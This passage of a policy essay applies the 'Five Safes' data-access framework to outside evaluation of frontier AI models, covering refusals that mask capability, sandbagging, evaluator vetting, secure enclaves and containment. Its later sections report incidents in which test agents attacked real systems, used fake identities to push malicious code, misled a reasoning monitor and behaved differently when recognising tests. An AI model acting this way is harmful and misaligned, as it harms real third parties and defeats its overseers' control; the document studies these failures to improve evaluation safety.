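Developers mainly safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding filters that block risky prompts and answers. Turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the filters turned off but no deeper access. For GPT-5, OpenAI also provided a version without filters or harmlessness training, and xAI and Z.ai reported doing the same for their models. Some developers therefore already give outside testers access with reduced safeguards, although the institute's comparison records no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

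An invented example shows what refusals can do to a result. Suppose that a model is able to complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but refuses 80% of the tasks at random. It attempts the remaining 20% and succeeds at 60% of those:

measured success = 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

The evaluator records a success rate of 12%, a fifth of the true figure, and might reasonably report that the model poses little threat.

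A careful evaluator would notice the refusals and correct for them. If the model attempts 20 of 100 tasks and completes 12, its corrected success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The only drawback is some loss of precision, because an estimate from 20 attempts has a margin of error more than twice as wide as one from 100.

The correction works only when refusals are random, but real safeguards target the most dangerous requests. Suppose the model attempts the 20 mildest of the 100 tasks and refuses the rest. If the mild tasks are also easy, it might complete 18 of them, and without safeguards it would have completed 42 of the other 80. The true rate is still 60%, but the corrected figure is 90%. If the model is bad at the mild tasks, it might complete only 6 of them, and without safeguards it would have completed 54 of the others. The true rate is still 60%, but the corrected figure is 30%.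 The evaluator cannot tell which case applies from the answers alone.

A model may also give a deliberately poor answer instead of refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Charnock and colleagues note that the raw chain of thought can help distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming. The standing instructions also help, because they may contain a rule that explains the failure. But neither shows what the model would have produced without its safeguards.

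The 12% figure fairly measures how often the model helps a user who asks once and gives up, which developers and regulators also need to know. But safeguards can fail after release, and anyone who gets past them has a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that reports only results with the safeguards on can make its system look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

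For a capability test, then, the more informative version is also the more hazardous one. The second half of Green and Ritchie's question helps somewhat, since an evaluator who studies cyberattacks does not need a model that also answers questions about pathogens. Removing the refusals in one field and keeping them in the others would resemble leaving unneeded variables out of a dataset. Charnock and colleagues do not list this option, but Hurel and colleagues describe a similar OpenAI programme, launched in February 2026, that gives vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive models for defensive work. The programme does not cover other kinds of testing, and a model that is permissive about cyberattacks is still dangerous in that field.

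### Whether access can be settled last

*The Five Safes of Risk-Based Anonymization* (Arbuckle and Ritchie, 2019) turns Ritchie's advice about order into a three-step procedure in which the custodian alters the data only at the end. *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* (Ritchie and Tava) also deals with the data only once the context is clear, and contrasts this with the traditional view that reducing the risk in the data solves every other problem.

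For a test of dangerous capabilities, the last step of that procedure, altering the asset, can ruin the result. If a developer has approved the project, vetted the evaluators and prepared a secure facility but is still uneasy, the remaining option is to put the model's refusals back. The evaluator might then measure 12% instead of 60%. A statistician who widens the age bands at the same stage also loses information, but anyone who opens the file can see that the bands are wide, whereas a score of 12% doesn't show that the model was altered.

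Green and Ritchie allow exceptions in which the level of detail is fixed in advance. A capability test belongs with these exceptions, because the question determines which version of the model the evaluator needs. If the other controls are too weak for that version, the developer can either strengthen them or refuse the test and state that the capability remains unmeasured. Either is better than running the test with the safeguards on and presenting the score as a measure of what the model can do.

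Ritchie's order works better for the depth of access. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure needs a version that will answer, but probably does not need gradients. The developer can settle the people and the setting first, then decide whether to add word probabilities, which would make the estimate more precise. This order does not work for an evaluator looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, so here the question also determines the depth of access, and the developer has to fit the other controls around it.

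## Safe projects and safe people: who may study a model, and for what

The research question often determines which version of a model an evaluator needs, so someone has to approve the question before arranging anything else. Custodians of statistics also begin by asking whether a proposed use of the data is lawful, ethical and worth the risk, and then ask whether the people proposing it are fit to carry it out. A developer can ask much the same about an evaluation, but if it answers these questions alone, it also chooses who examines its product and what they look for.

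### The purpose test

Ritchie and Tava argue that approving a project's purpose differs in kind from the other four decisions. "Safe projects" covers the conceptual question of whether a use of the data is justified at all. Safe people, settings and outputs are ways of carrying out that decision, and the level of detail in the data is whatever remains to be settled. Ritchie and Tava therefore suggest that the framework might be better described as "One Plus Four Safes".

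Ritchie and Tava's evidence comes from Australia, where the federal government proposed a data-sharing system based on the Five Safes and began consulting on it in 2018. Privacy advocates, lawyers, researchers and the security services all took part, and most of their concerns were about purpose. They wanted to know who would decide what was in the public interest, and how the government would stop a department from reusing data for something nobody had approved. Ritchie and Tava conclude that a custodian should first define a project's scope, users and duration, and then weigh its likely benefits against its costs and risks. They see no reason to take a project further if the custodian cannot do this.

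A consultation shows what people worry about, and they could worry most about purpose even if it were only one dimension among five. But the argument for treating purpose as more than that is stronger for frontier models than for datasets. A secure laboratory can often offer the same file to an economist and an epidemiologist, whereas a developer has to fit the version of the model to the research question.

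Ritchie and Tava admit that the hardest part of the test is calculating the benefit to society, because so much of it cannot be measured. An evaluation mainly produces information, so its benefit depends on who receives the result and what they can still do about it. An evaluation of whether a model could help with a bioweapon is more useful before release, when someone can still delay it, than a year later. An application could therefore name the decision the result will inform.

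The custodian also asks whether the project could be done with less access. A researcher developing a new method for reading a model's internals can often use a model whose weights are public, but someone checking the safeguards of a particular product needs access to that product.

The table extends these questions to people. Nobody appears to have published such a list for frontier models, so the last column is an inference from statistical practice.

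| What the custodian asks | Confidential statistics | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use lawful and ethical? | Data protection law and ethics review | Also whether the test could itself hurt someone, for instance by attacking a real computer system |
| Who benefits? | The public, through published research | Whoever must decide about release, safeguards or regulation |
| Is this much access necessary? | Would a less detailed file do? | Would the public version or an open model do? |
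| Are the people competent? | Statistical skill and training in confidentiality | Skill in drawing out capabilities and training in handling dangerous material |
| Will they keep to the rules? | Contracts and penalties | Contracts and penalties, plus a check for rival clients |

### Training and accreditation

Secure laboratories train researchers mainly to prevent leaks. Researchers who evaluate a model also need to be good at testing it, because an unskilled evaluator may fail to draw out a dangerous capability and report that the model lacks it. Even skilled evaluators find such capabilities hard to draw out. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several techniques for doing so, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it software tools, but the institute concedes that it is still far from the level a determined attacker might reach. An accreditation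 course for evaluators would therefore have to teach testing skills as well as confidentiality.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, asks for external evaluators who have expertise in the risk they are testing and experience of evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential commercial information.

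METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, illustrates the access that such evaluators might receive. The template's hypothetical developer promises them the most capable versions of its model for each serious risk it has identified, including versions with minimal safeguards, along with the model's reasoning traces. The promise does not apply if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. METR does not claim that the template is good enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels, but it treats access to a reduced-safeguard version as a normal part of outside evaluation, which many access programmes do not.

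Even with the qualifications and the promise of access, the developer chooses the evaluator. It could comply by picking the qualified group it finds easiest to work with.

### Developers as gatekeepers

A developer's conflict of interest can distort what the public learns about its model even if everyone is honest. If a developer invites five groups to test for the risks it already worries about, it may get five accurate reports and still learn nothing about a risk it overlooked. The AI Security Institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to test as one advantage of independence. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model also has a reason not to annoy the developer.

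Harrington and Vermeulen, of the consultancy AWO, studied this gatekeeping with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They examined access to closed models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, mostly through desk research and interviews in March and April 2024. They found that developers could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Inflection, for example, brought in outside testers for bioengineering because it considered that area high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers for GPT-4 had been mostly English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK, and later recruited more widely. Other researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's staff helped applicants get into its programmes. AISI could not get access to some models before release, although developers had promised it.

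These examples show that developers had the opportunity to steer research, but none shows a developer rejecting a project because it feared the result. Such a rejection would be hard to detect from outside, since an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer rejected the project for that reason or has a backlog. Harrington and Vermeulen note that developers may have backlogs, partly because they devote few resources to selection.

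AISI now regularly tests models before their release. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that gave safety researchers free credits to use their models, typically worth up to about $1,000. The usual rules on use still applied, so researchers could send more queries to the ordinary product but could not run tests that those rules forbid. The institute found no such programme at Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, although all four had published the weights of at least one model. For deep access at Anthropic, the institute cited one person, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had been given the same access as an employee.

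### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made access depend explicitly on user and purpose in 2026, when it restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Its Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, let partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software (Anthropic, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

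Here, approving the people and approving the purpose reinforced each other. A company that maintains a widely used operating system has an obvious reason to look for flaws in it, and would suffer if attackers found them first. The company's identity is therefore good evidence of how it will use the model. Including Google, a rival developer, also suggests that Anthropic did not choose partners simply to protect its market position.

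The Glasswing partners were examining their own software, whereas an independent evaluator examines the developer's model and may publish unwelcome findings about it. Glasswing shows that a developer can select users for a dangerous model and hold them to a purpose that suits both sides, but it is poor evidence of how the same developer would treat a critic.

CyberScoop reported that Anthropic started Project Glasswing with roughly 50 partners and then added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it also planned to give many more organisations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks. On 6 October it opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work, with filters that block less. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Applications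 give outsiders a fairer chance than a list of chosen partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Moving the decision outside the company

Several remedies would take some of this power away from developers.

| Remedy | Who judges the project and the people | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | A board drawn from universities, industry, civil society and affected groups | Accept, reject or defer any proposal |
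| Independently mediated programme | A public body, or one that the industry funds | Depends on whether a law backs the programme |
| Pre-registered research plans | The developer, if its systems flag an account | Compare the account's activity with the plan |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Ask for changes on limited grounds |

Percy Liang and co-authors proposed a review board in 2022. Researchers would submit their goals, the access they needed and an ethics statement, and the board would recommend which proposals to accept. Because the developer would make the final decision, the board's influence would depend on the risk of public embarrassment. If the board published its recommendations, the developer would have to explain why it had ignored one.

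Harrington and Vermeulen would go further and let an independent body vet researchers and authorise their access to models and internal documents. AISI or a similar institution could run the programme, which would be voluntary for developers at first. But Harrington and Vermeulen note that some developers had been reluctant to work with AISI, and think a legal obligation may be necessary.

Pre-registration addresses a narrower problem. Developers may suspend the accounts of researchers who test a public model for dangerous behaviour, because these researchers can look like attackers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2024) suggests that researchers register their identity and plans beforehand. Staff could then check a suspended account against its plan and restore it if the researcher had acted in good faith. This would protect people who already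 have ordinary access, but it would not help anyone get a reduced-safeguard version.

Longpre and co-authors also proposed that several organisations each authorise researchers in their own networks and take responsibility for any misuse. If one organisation turned a researcher down, the researcher could then try another.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the only one of these remedies with the force of law. Article 40(4) lets "vetted researchers" obtain unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free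 of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. The regulator in the country of the company's EU base has 80 working days to decide whether to ask the company for the data. It also sets the conditions of access and can consult experts independent of both sides.

The procedure thus covers both approvals, and the company under study decides neither. Applicants have found it demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their application to study paid political content on TikTok, submitted on the day the system opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected it in February 2026 for failing five of seven conditions. The team could not even prove that its members were university researchers, because it had sent documents in the wrong language. They had expected something like a grant application, but concluded that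 it was a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security officers from the start. They still think strict conditions are right for such sensitive data.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

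Under a separate provision, Article 40(12), researchers apply to the companies themselves for public data. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. This suggests that when companies decide, a researcher's chances depend heavily on the company. The figures do not show which kind of gatekeeper is better, because the two routes cover different data. The Commission has fined X €40 million over this provision, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*.

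On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission classed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services.

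Article 40 may therefore help people who want to study how the public uses ChatGPT, but it is poorly suited to evaluating frontier models. It provides for access to data, and the regulation's examples, such as records of content moderation and tests of new features, do not include running a model without its safeguards. An evaluation company with developers as clients might also struggle to declare that it is independent of commercial interests. The 80 working days amount to 16 weeks, whereas evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its launch. A regulator could shorten the wait by accrediting evaluators and approving standing programmes of tests before a particular model exists.

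### The case for a veto

Developers have good reasons to want the final decision on who gets access. They know more than a review board about what an unreleased model can do, and may have noticed suspicious activity that they cannot safely make public. If the board gives the wrong person access to a reduced-safeguard version, other people could be harmed and the developer may be blamed. Some applicants also work for competitors. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that asking for a researcher's profile and plan is a valid way to screen applicants, even though developers can abuse it.

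These reasons support a veto on security grounds, but not over research that is merely embarrassing. Ritchie and Tava similarly point out that refusing to share data can seem neutral to the data holder while depriving everyone else of a benefit. They think a large collective gain can justify minor damage to one party, such as a risk to the data holder's reputation.

Under Article 40, a company can object either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. For the second objection, the regulator considers whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce it. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial considerations may change how researchers get access but do not automatically justify refusing it. A company that still disagrees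 can ask for mediation, which it must pay for and which lasts at most 40 working days. If the two sides fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands.

A similar rule for models would need to make both suspension and review faster. A developer that suspects an evaluator of misuse should be able to cut off access at once, because later mediation cannot undo a cyberattack. The developer would then have to justify the decision to someone outside the company within days, so that it could not win a dispute by waiting until after the launch.

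### Questions that nobody can state in advance

A purpose test relies on applicants knowing what they want to find out. It worked for Anthropic's pilot with conversation logs, where each group submitted its questions beforehand, but it works less well for exploratory testing. The AI Security Institute distinguishes two kinds of probing. In scenario-based probing, testers check whether a model can help with steps they defined beforehand. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. They could state that aim in an application, but they couldn't describe in advance the behaviour that would make the probing worthwhile.

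Researchers who use Article 40 have a similar problem, because they must request data they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but according to Bruns, Weller described the catalogues published so far as superficial. A developer could help evaluators more by describing a model's tools, versions and safeguards before they apply for access.

An approval could also set boundaries without fixing the research questions. It would name the kinds of risk under study, the model version, the people involved and the end date, and it could forbid particular actions, such as contacting real computer systems. The AI Security Institute's tiered testing offers one way to handle unexpected results. The institute begins with automated tests across many areas, which take a few days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of closer work by people, and a very worrying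 one to several weeks with outside experts. A custodian could likewise approve light testing broadly and require a specific finding before granting deeper access.

A broad approval risks letting people do almost anything, which participants in the Australian consultation feared about the reuse of data. If evaluators pre-register their boundaries and the system logs their activity, a reviewer can later check whether they stayed within those boundaries, even though nobody predicted the questions they would ask.

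### Vetted people can change

Every scheme described so far depends on judging people correctly. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020), a broader critique of the framework, argues that the idea of "safe people" is flawed. Intelligence and defence agencies spend heavily on vetting their staff, and some still betray them. Motives also change after vetting. Many breaches begin without any intent to harm, out of curiosity about a neighbour or a former partner. Culnane and colleagues add that the temptation grows when the chance of getting caught is small.

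Examples of betrayal show that vetting sometimes fails, but not how often, or how much worse things would be without it. The risk also depends on how many people have access. If, for illustration, one vetted person in a thousand would misuse a model, a team of ten evaluators would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. A programme with 200 organisations and ten users in each would include about two on average. Vetting that is adequate for a small evaluation could therefore be too weak for a programme the size of Glasswing.

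With a model, a curious evaluator might try an unrestricted version on something outside the project. Monitoring reduces this temptation and catches those who give in to it, which illustrates Green and Ritchie's point that people's behaviour depends on the setting.

Evaluators' circumstances can also change after a background check. Someone may accept a job with a rival developer halfway through a project, or their organisation may take on a new funder. Accreditation should therefore expire, and evaluators should have to report new interests. Under Article 40, the Irish regulator can end a researcher's access at any time if they no longer meet the conditions, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. That power is useful only if the regulator learns of the change, and researchers who have lost their independence may be the least likely to report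 it.

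## Safe settings: where and how the model is run

Vetted people can change, so a secure laboratory also limits what they can do. Staff keep the data on the laboratory's own computers and decide which software researchers may use. They log what each researcher does and close their account when the project ends. A careless or dishonest researcher can do much less damage there than with a copy of the data at home.

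Meta had none of these limits in place when it sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and the model leaked. Approval was Meta's last effective control, because it could not get the copies back. More careful vetting would have lowered the risk, but this kind of scheme fails as soon as one recipient shares the files.

### Five ways to give an outsider access

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so an evaluator has to work with them indirectly. The table compares five ways of doing this. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and many of the entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

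| Setting | What enters | What the evaluator can do | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interface | Prompts | Query the public product | Prompts and answers | Answers | Safeguards hide capabilities; usage limits keep samples small |
| Research interface | Prompts, fine-tuning data, requests for internals | Query special versions and use selected internals | Every request | Answers and selected internals | Developer must build it; it supports only the methods its designers foresaw |
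| Code for the developer to run | Code and test data | Any analysis the developer agrees to run | Code, test data and results | Results | Staff must review the code; correcting mistakes is slow |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted model, encrypted tests, agreed program | Run the agreed program | Program and agreed results | Program and agreed results | Heavy computation; difficult to organise |
| On-site work | The evaluator, with tests | Use internals under supervision | Potentially everything | Whatever the developer makes available | Travel, escorts and staff time |

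A commercial interface is the easiest setting to arrange, since anyone with an account can start testing the same day. It also lets the evaluator test what the public gets. But it is available only after release and with the safeguards on, and Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits may keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

A short calculation shows how much those limits matter. Suppose an evaluator makes n independent requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the model's true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit:

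highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If all 300 answers in a test are harmless, the evaluator can rule out a rate of dangerous answers above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless answers. An evaluator limited to 300 requests therefore cannot rule out that the model gives a dangerous answer once in every 200 tries.

A research interface exposes more than the public product does, such as word probabilities, fine-tuning or selected activations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort test methods by the access they need. Attempting to bypass a model's safeguards requires only queries. Searching for a backdoor with gradients requires some access to the model's internals, and tracing the circuits that produce an answer requires access to nearly all of them. The developer's choice of what to expose therefore determines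 which research is possible, and a new method may need a value the interface doesn't return.

Evaluators can avoid a fixed menu by sending code for the developer to run, as Shevlane suggested. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters. The evaluator could first debug the code on an open model, much as OpenSAFELY's users debug theirs on dummy data. The developer's staff would then read the code, run it on the real model and return the results.

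The drawback is delay, because someone studying a model's internals usually looks at one result before deciding what to try next. If each round of review took two business days, ten rounds would use up the EU code's minimum of 20 business days. Staff also have to check that the code does not leak the weights, although the size of the weights makes them harder to leak. If the weights filled a terabyte, a results file capped at 10 megabytes could hold only 0.001% of them.

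Anthropic's pilot with conversation logs worked in a similar way but did not give access to the model's internals. The case for running outsiders' code on a closed model is therefore based more on analogy than on results.

### Secure enclaves and on-site work

In all three arrangements, the developer could read the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer's hardware, could prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it.

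To run an evaluation in an enclave, the developer and the evaluator would first agree on a program. The hardware loads the program, computes a short fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Each side checks the signature to make sure the enclave contains the agreed program and nothing else. The developer then supplies the key that unlocks the weights, and the evaluator supplies the key that unlocks the tests. The program runs the tests and releases only the results both sides agreed to release. Neither side has to show its secrets to the other, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

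Tlaie and Farrell list verification of inputs separately from privacy among the technical safeguards for remote evaluation. An evaluator needs both, because a developer could load a safer model than the one it plans to sell. The program could take a fingerprint of the weights so that the evaluator can confirm that two sessions used the same model. But this would not prove that customers receive that model unless the developer also let someone check the weights behind the public product.

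Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and think such tools must become more efficient at large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. They say the same of zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the weights. The agreed program also restricts research, because an evaluator who sees something odd has to write a new program and get the developer's agreement before following it up.

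On-site work suits exploration better, because the evaluator can follow up a surprising result the same afternoon and question the people who built the model. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format but consider it unfeasible at present, and concentrate on remote evaluation. Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic and list precautions that are routine in other industries, such as document-reading rooms, escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. These precautions take up staff time, and an escort who is there to prevent theft can also observe the evaluator's test.

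Under a recent agreement, Anthropic is giving METR, an outside organization, unusually deep access to investigate several past incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. METR may read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Evaluators have sometimes had only a few days with a new model. The agreement suggests that a developer can allow far more time when it has a serious reason to, but it is less clear whether it would do so before a launch.

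### An asset that can act

Records in a laboratory do nothing by themselves, so the staff have to guard only against people. Evaluators now often test a model as an agent, giving it a goal and some software tools and letting it work for hours without a person approving each step. The setting then includes both the servers that hold the weights and the machine on which the agent runs commands. A developer can protect the weights perfectly and still have no control over what the agent does from the other machine. An enclave would not help, because it keeps its contents secret but does not stop an agent from using any connection it has.

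AISI encountered this problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data, in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, on virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. To measure what a capable attacker could do, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Both choices were common practice in frontier evaluations.

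In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

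AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

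None of the agents broke out of its virtual machine. The boundary worked as AISI had designed it, which included letting the agents reach the public internet. One agent posted public instructions there for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This was a security problem, and it was also a problem for the research because the runs were no longer fully independent.

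Several mistakes made the behaviour more likely. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, it had also mistakenly ruled out the only route to a solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 had ten runs with this error and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. Some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed, so the error cannot explain every case.

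AISI writes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Even a clean record over Mythos 5's 43 runs would have been weak evidence, because by the formula above it would have ruled out only incident rates above about 7%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that incidents occurred in nine of the 43 runs, about a fifth.

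### Why instructions are not enough

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the test. If this was simply a mistake, clearer information might have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced the internet with a simulator, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

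With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would normally put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, an instruction with that failure rate cannot replace closing the connection.

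Six of the seven models in these replays, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models attacked much less often, but XenoSpectrum reports that they explain the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. It is safer to design a setting on the assumption that AISI's explanation may be right.

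Anthropic had already found a similar problem in tests built by one of its partners. In a separate assessment, it describes four incidents in which its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted some of its records. Although AISI had opened the connection on purpose and the partner had done so by accident, the agents were equally free to act in both cases. Someone therefore has to test the boundary itself before the evaluation begins, rather than rely on the instructions.

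These incidents also show the limits of logging, which did not stop anything at the time. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, and the company found it in the logs only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Monitoring that can interrupt a run is more useful, but how useful depends on what the monitor checks. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the target was simulated. A monitor that checks where the agent's traffic goes would be harder to mislead in this way.

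### Containing the model as well as the researcher

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. The weak setting therefore interrupted AISI's most sensitive work for about two months, long enough to miss the launch of a model.

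Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing its models. OpenAI also used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these environments, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. Few external evaluators could afford testing on that scale, which is an argument for developers or governments to provide a contained facility that several evaluators can share.

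The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which agents have tools or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. It warns organisations against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends login credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke, and it tells operators to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The agent itself may hold these credentials, whereas the accounts that a secure laboratory closes belong to researchers.

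Similar problems continued after the July incident was publicized. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, in which agents from an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data. The evaluation concerned alignment, so an agent can apparently go out of bounds even when the test is not about hacking.

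AISI (2026) now holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This requires an addition to the Five Safes. The usual question about settings is whether the facility limits unauthorised use, which assumes that the user is a person. With an agent, the custodian must also ask whether the facility limits what the model can do if it ignores its instructions.

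Somebody has to be responsible for the answer. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their controls to the developer, the evaluator or both, but they held their workshops before these incidents, and their scope excludes government regulators. In an agent test, the evaluator often runs the machine where the agent acts, while the developer decides whether to turn off the filters. Each can reasonably refuse to start until the other has done its part. Anthropic already requires outside partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A developer could also use such conditions as an excuse to turn away an unwelcome evaluator, so it should publish them and apply them equally to everyone.

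Containment can also make research results less reliable. AISI opened the internet connection because real attackers have one, and a model in a sealed simulation may detect that something is missing. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Good behaviour from a model that has detected a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

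Evaluators can avoid much of this drawback. AISI says its agents had internet access so that they could download tools. An evaluator could instead keep copies of the tools on a local server, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Simulated people and projects could replace the rest of the internet, although they would have to be realistic. Some questions about how an agent behaves on the open internet would still be unanswered, and the evaluator should report them as untested.

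### Keeping the test secret

AISI and Anthropic could not have reconstructed these incidents without detailed logs. But a developer that logs an evaluator's queries also learns what the test contains, and may train its next model to pass it.

It might do so without meaning to cheat. Its engineers might add the logged conversations to the next model's training data, or adjust a filter to block the exact prompts that got through. Suppose an evaluator has written 200 questions about a dangerous subject. It puts 100 of them to the current model, which answers 60, and keeps the rest back. The developer then trains the next model to refuse the 100 questions in its logs. If the evaluator puts all 200 to the new model, it might answer none of the old questions and 60 of the new ones:

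measured rate = (0 + 60) / 200 = 30%

The overall rate has halved, although the model still answers questions it has not seen as often as before. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the rate on seen questions, which is 0%, with the rate on new ones, which is 60%. But a question is no longer new once it has been used, so experts have to write replacements. For agents, a task may be a simulated network, which is much more expensive to replace than a question.

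The setting affects how well an evaluator can protect its tests. Code sent to the developer may reveal both the questions and how they are scored. With an interface, the evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's promise not to log its queries, and can't easily check whether the developer keeps it. An enclave protects the tests by technical means, but it also prevents the developer from noticing if a vetted evaluator starts asking a version of the model with reduced safeguards for help with a real attack.

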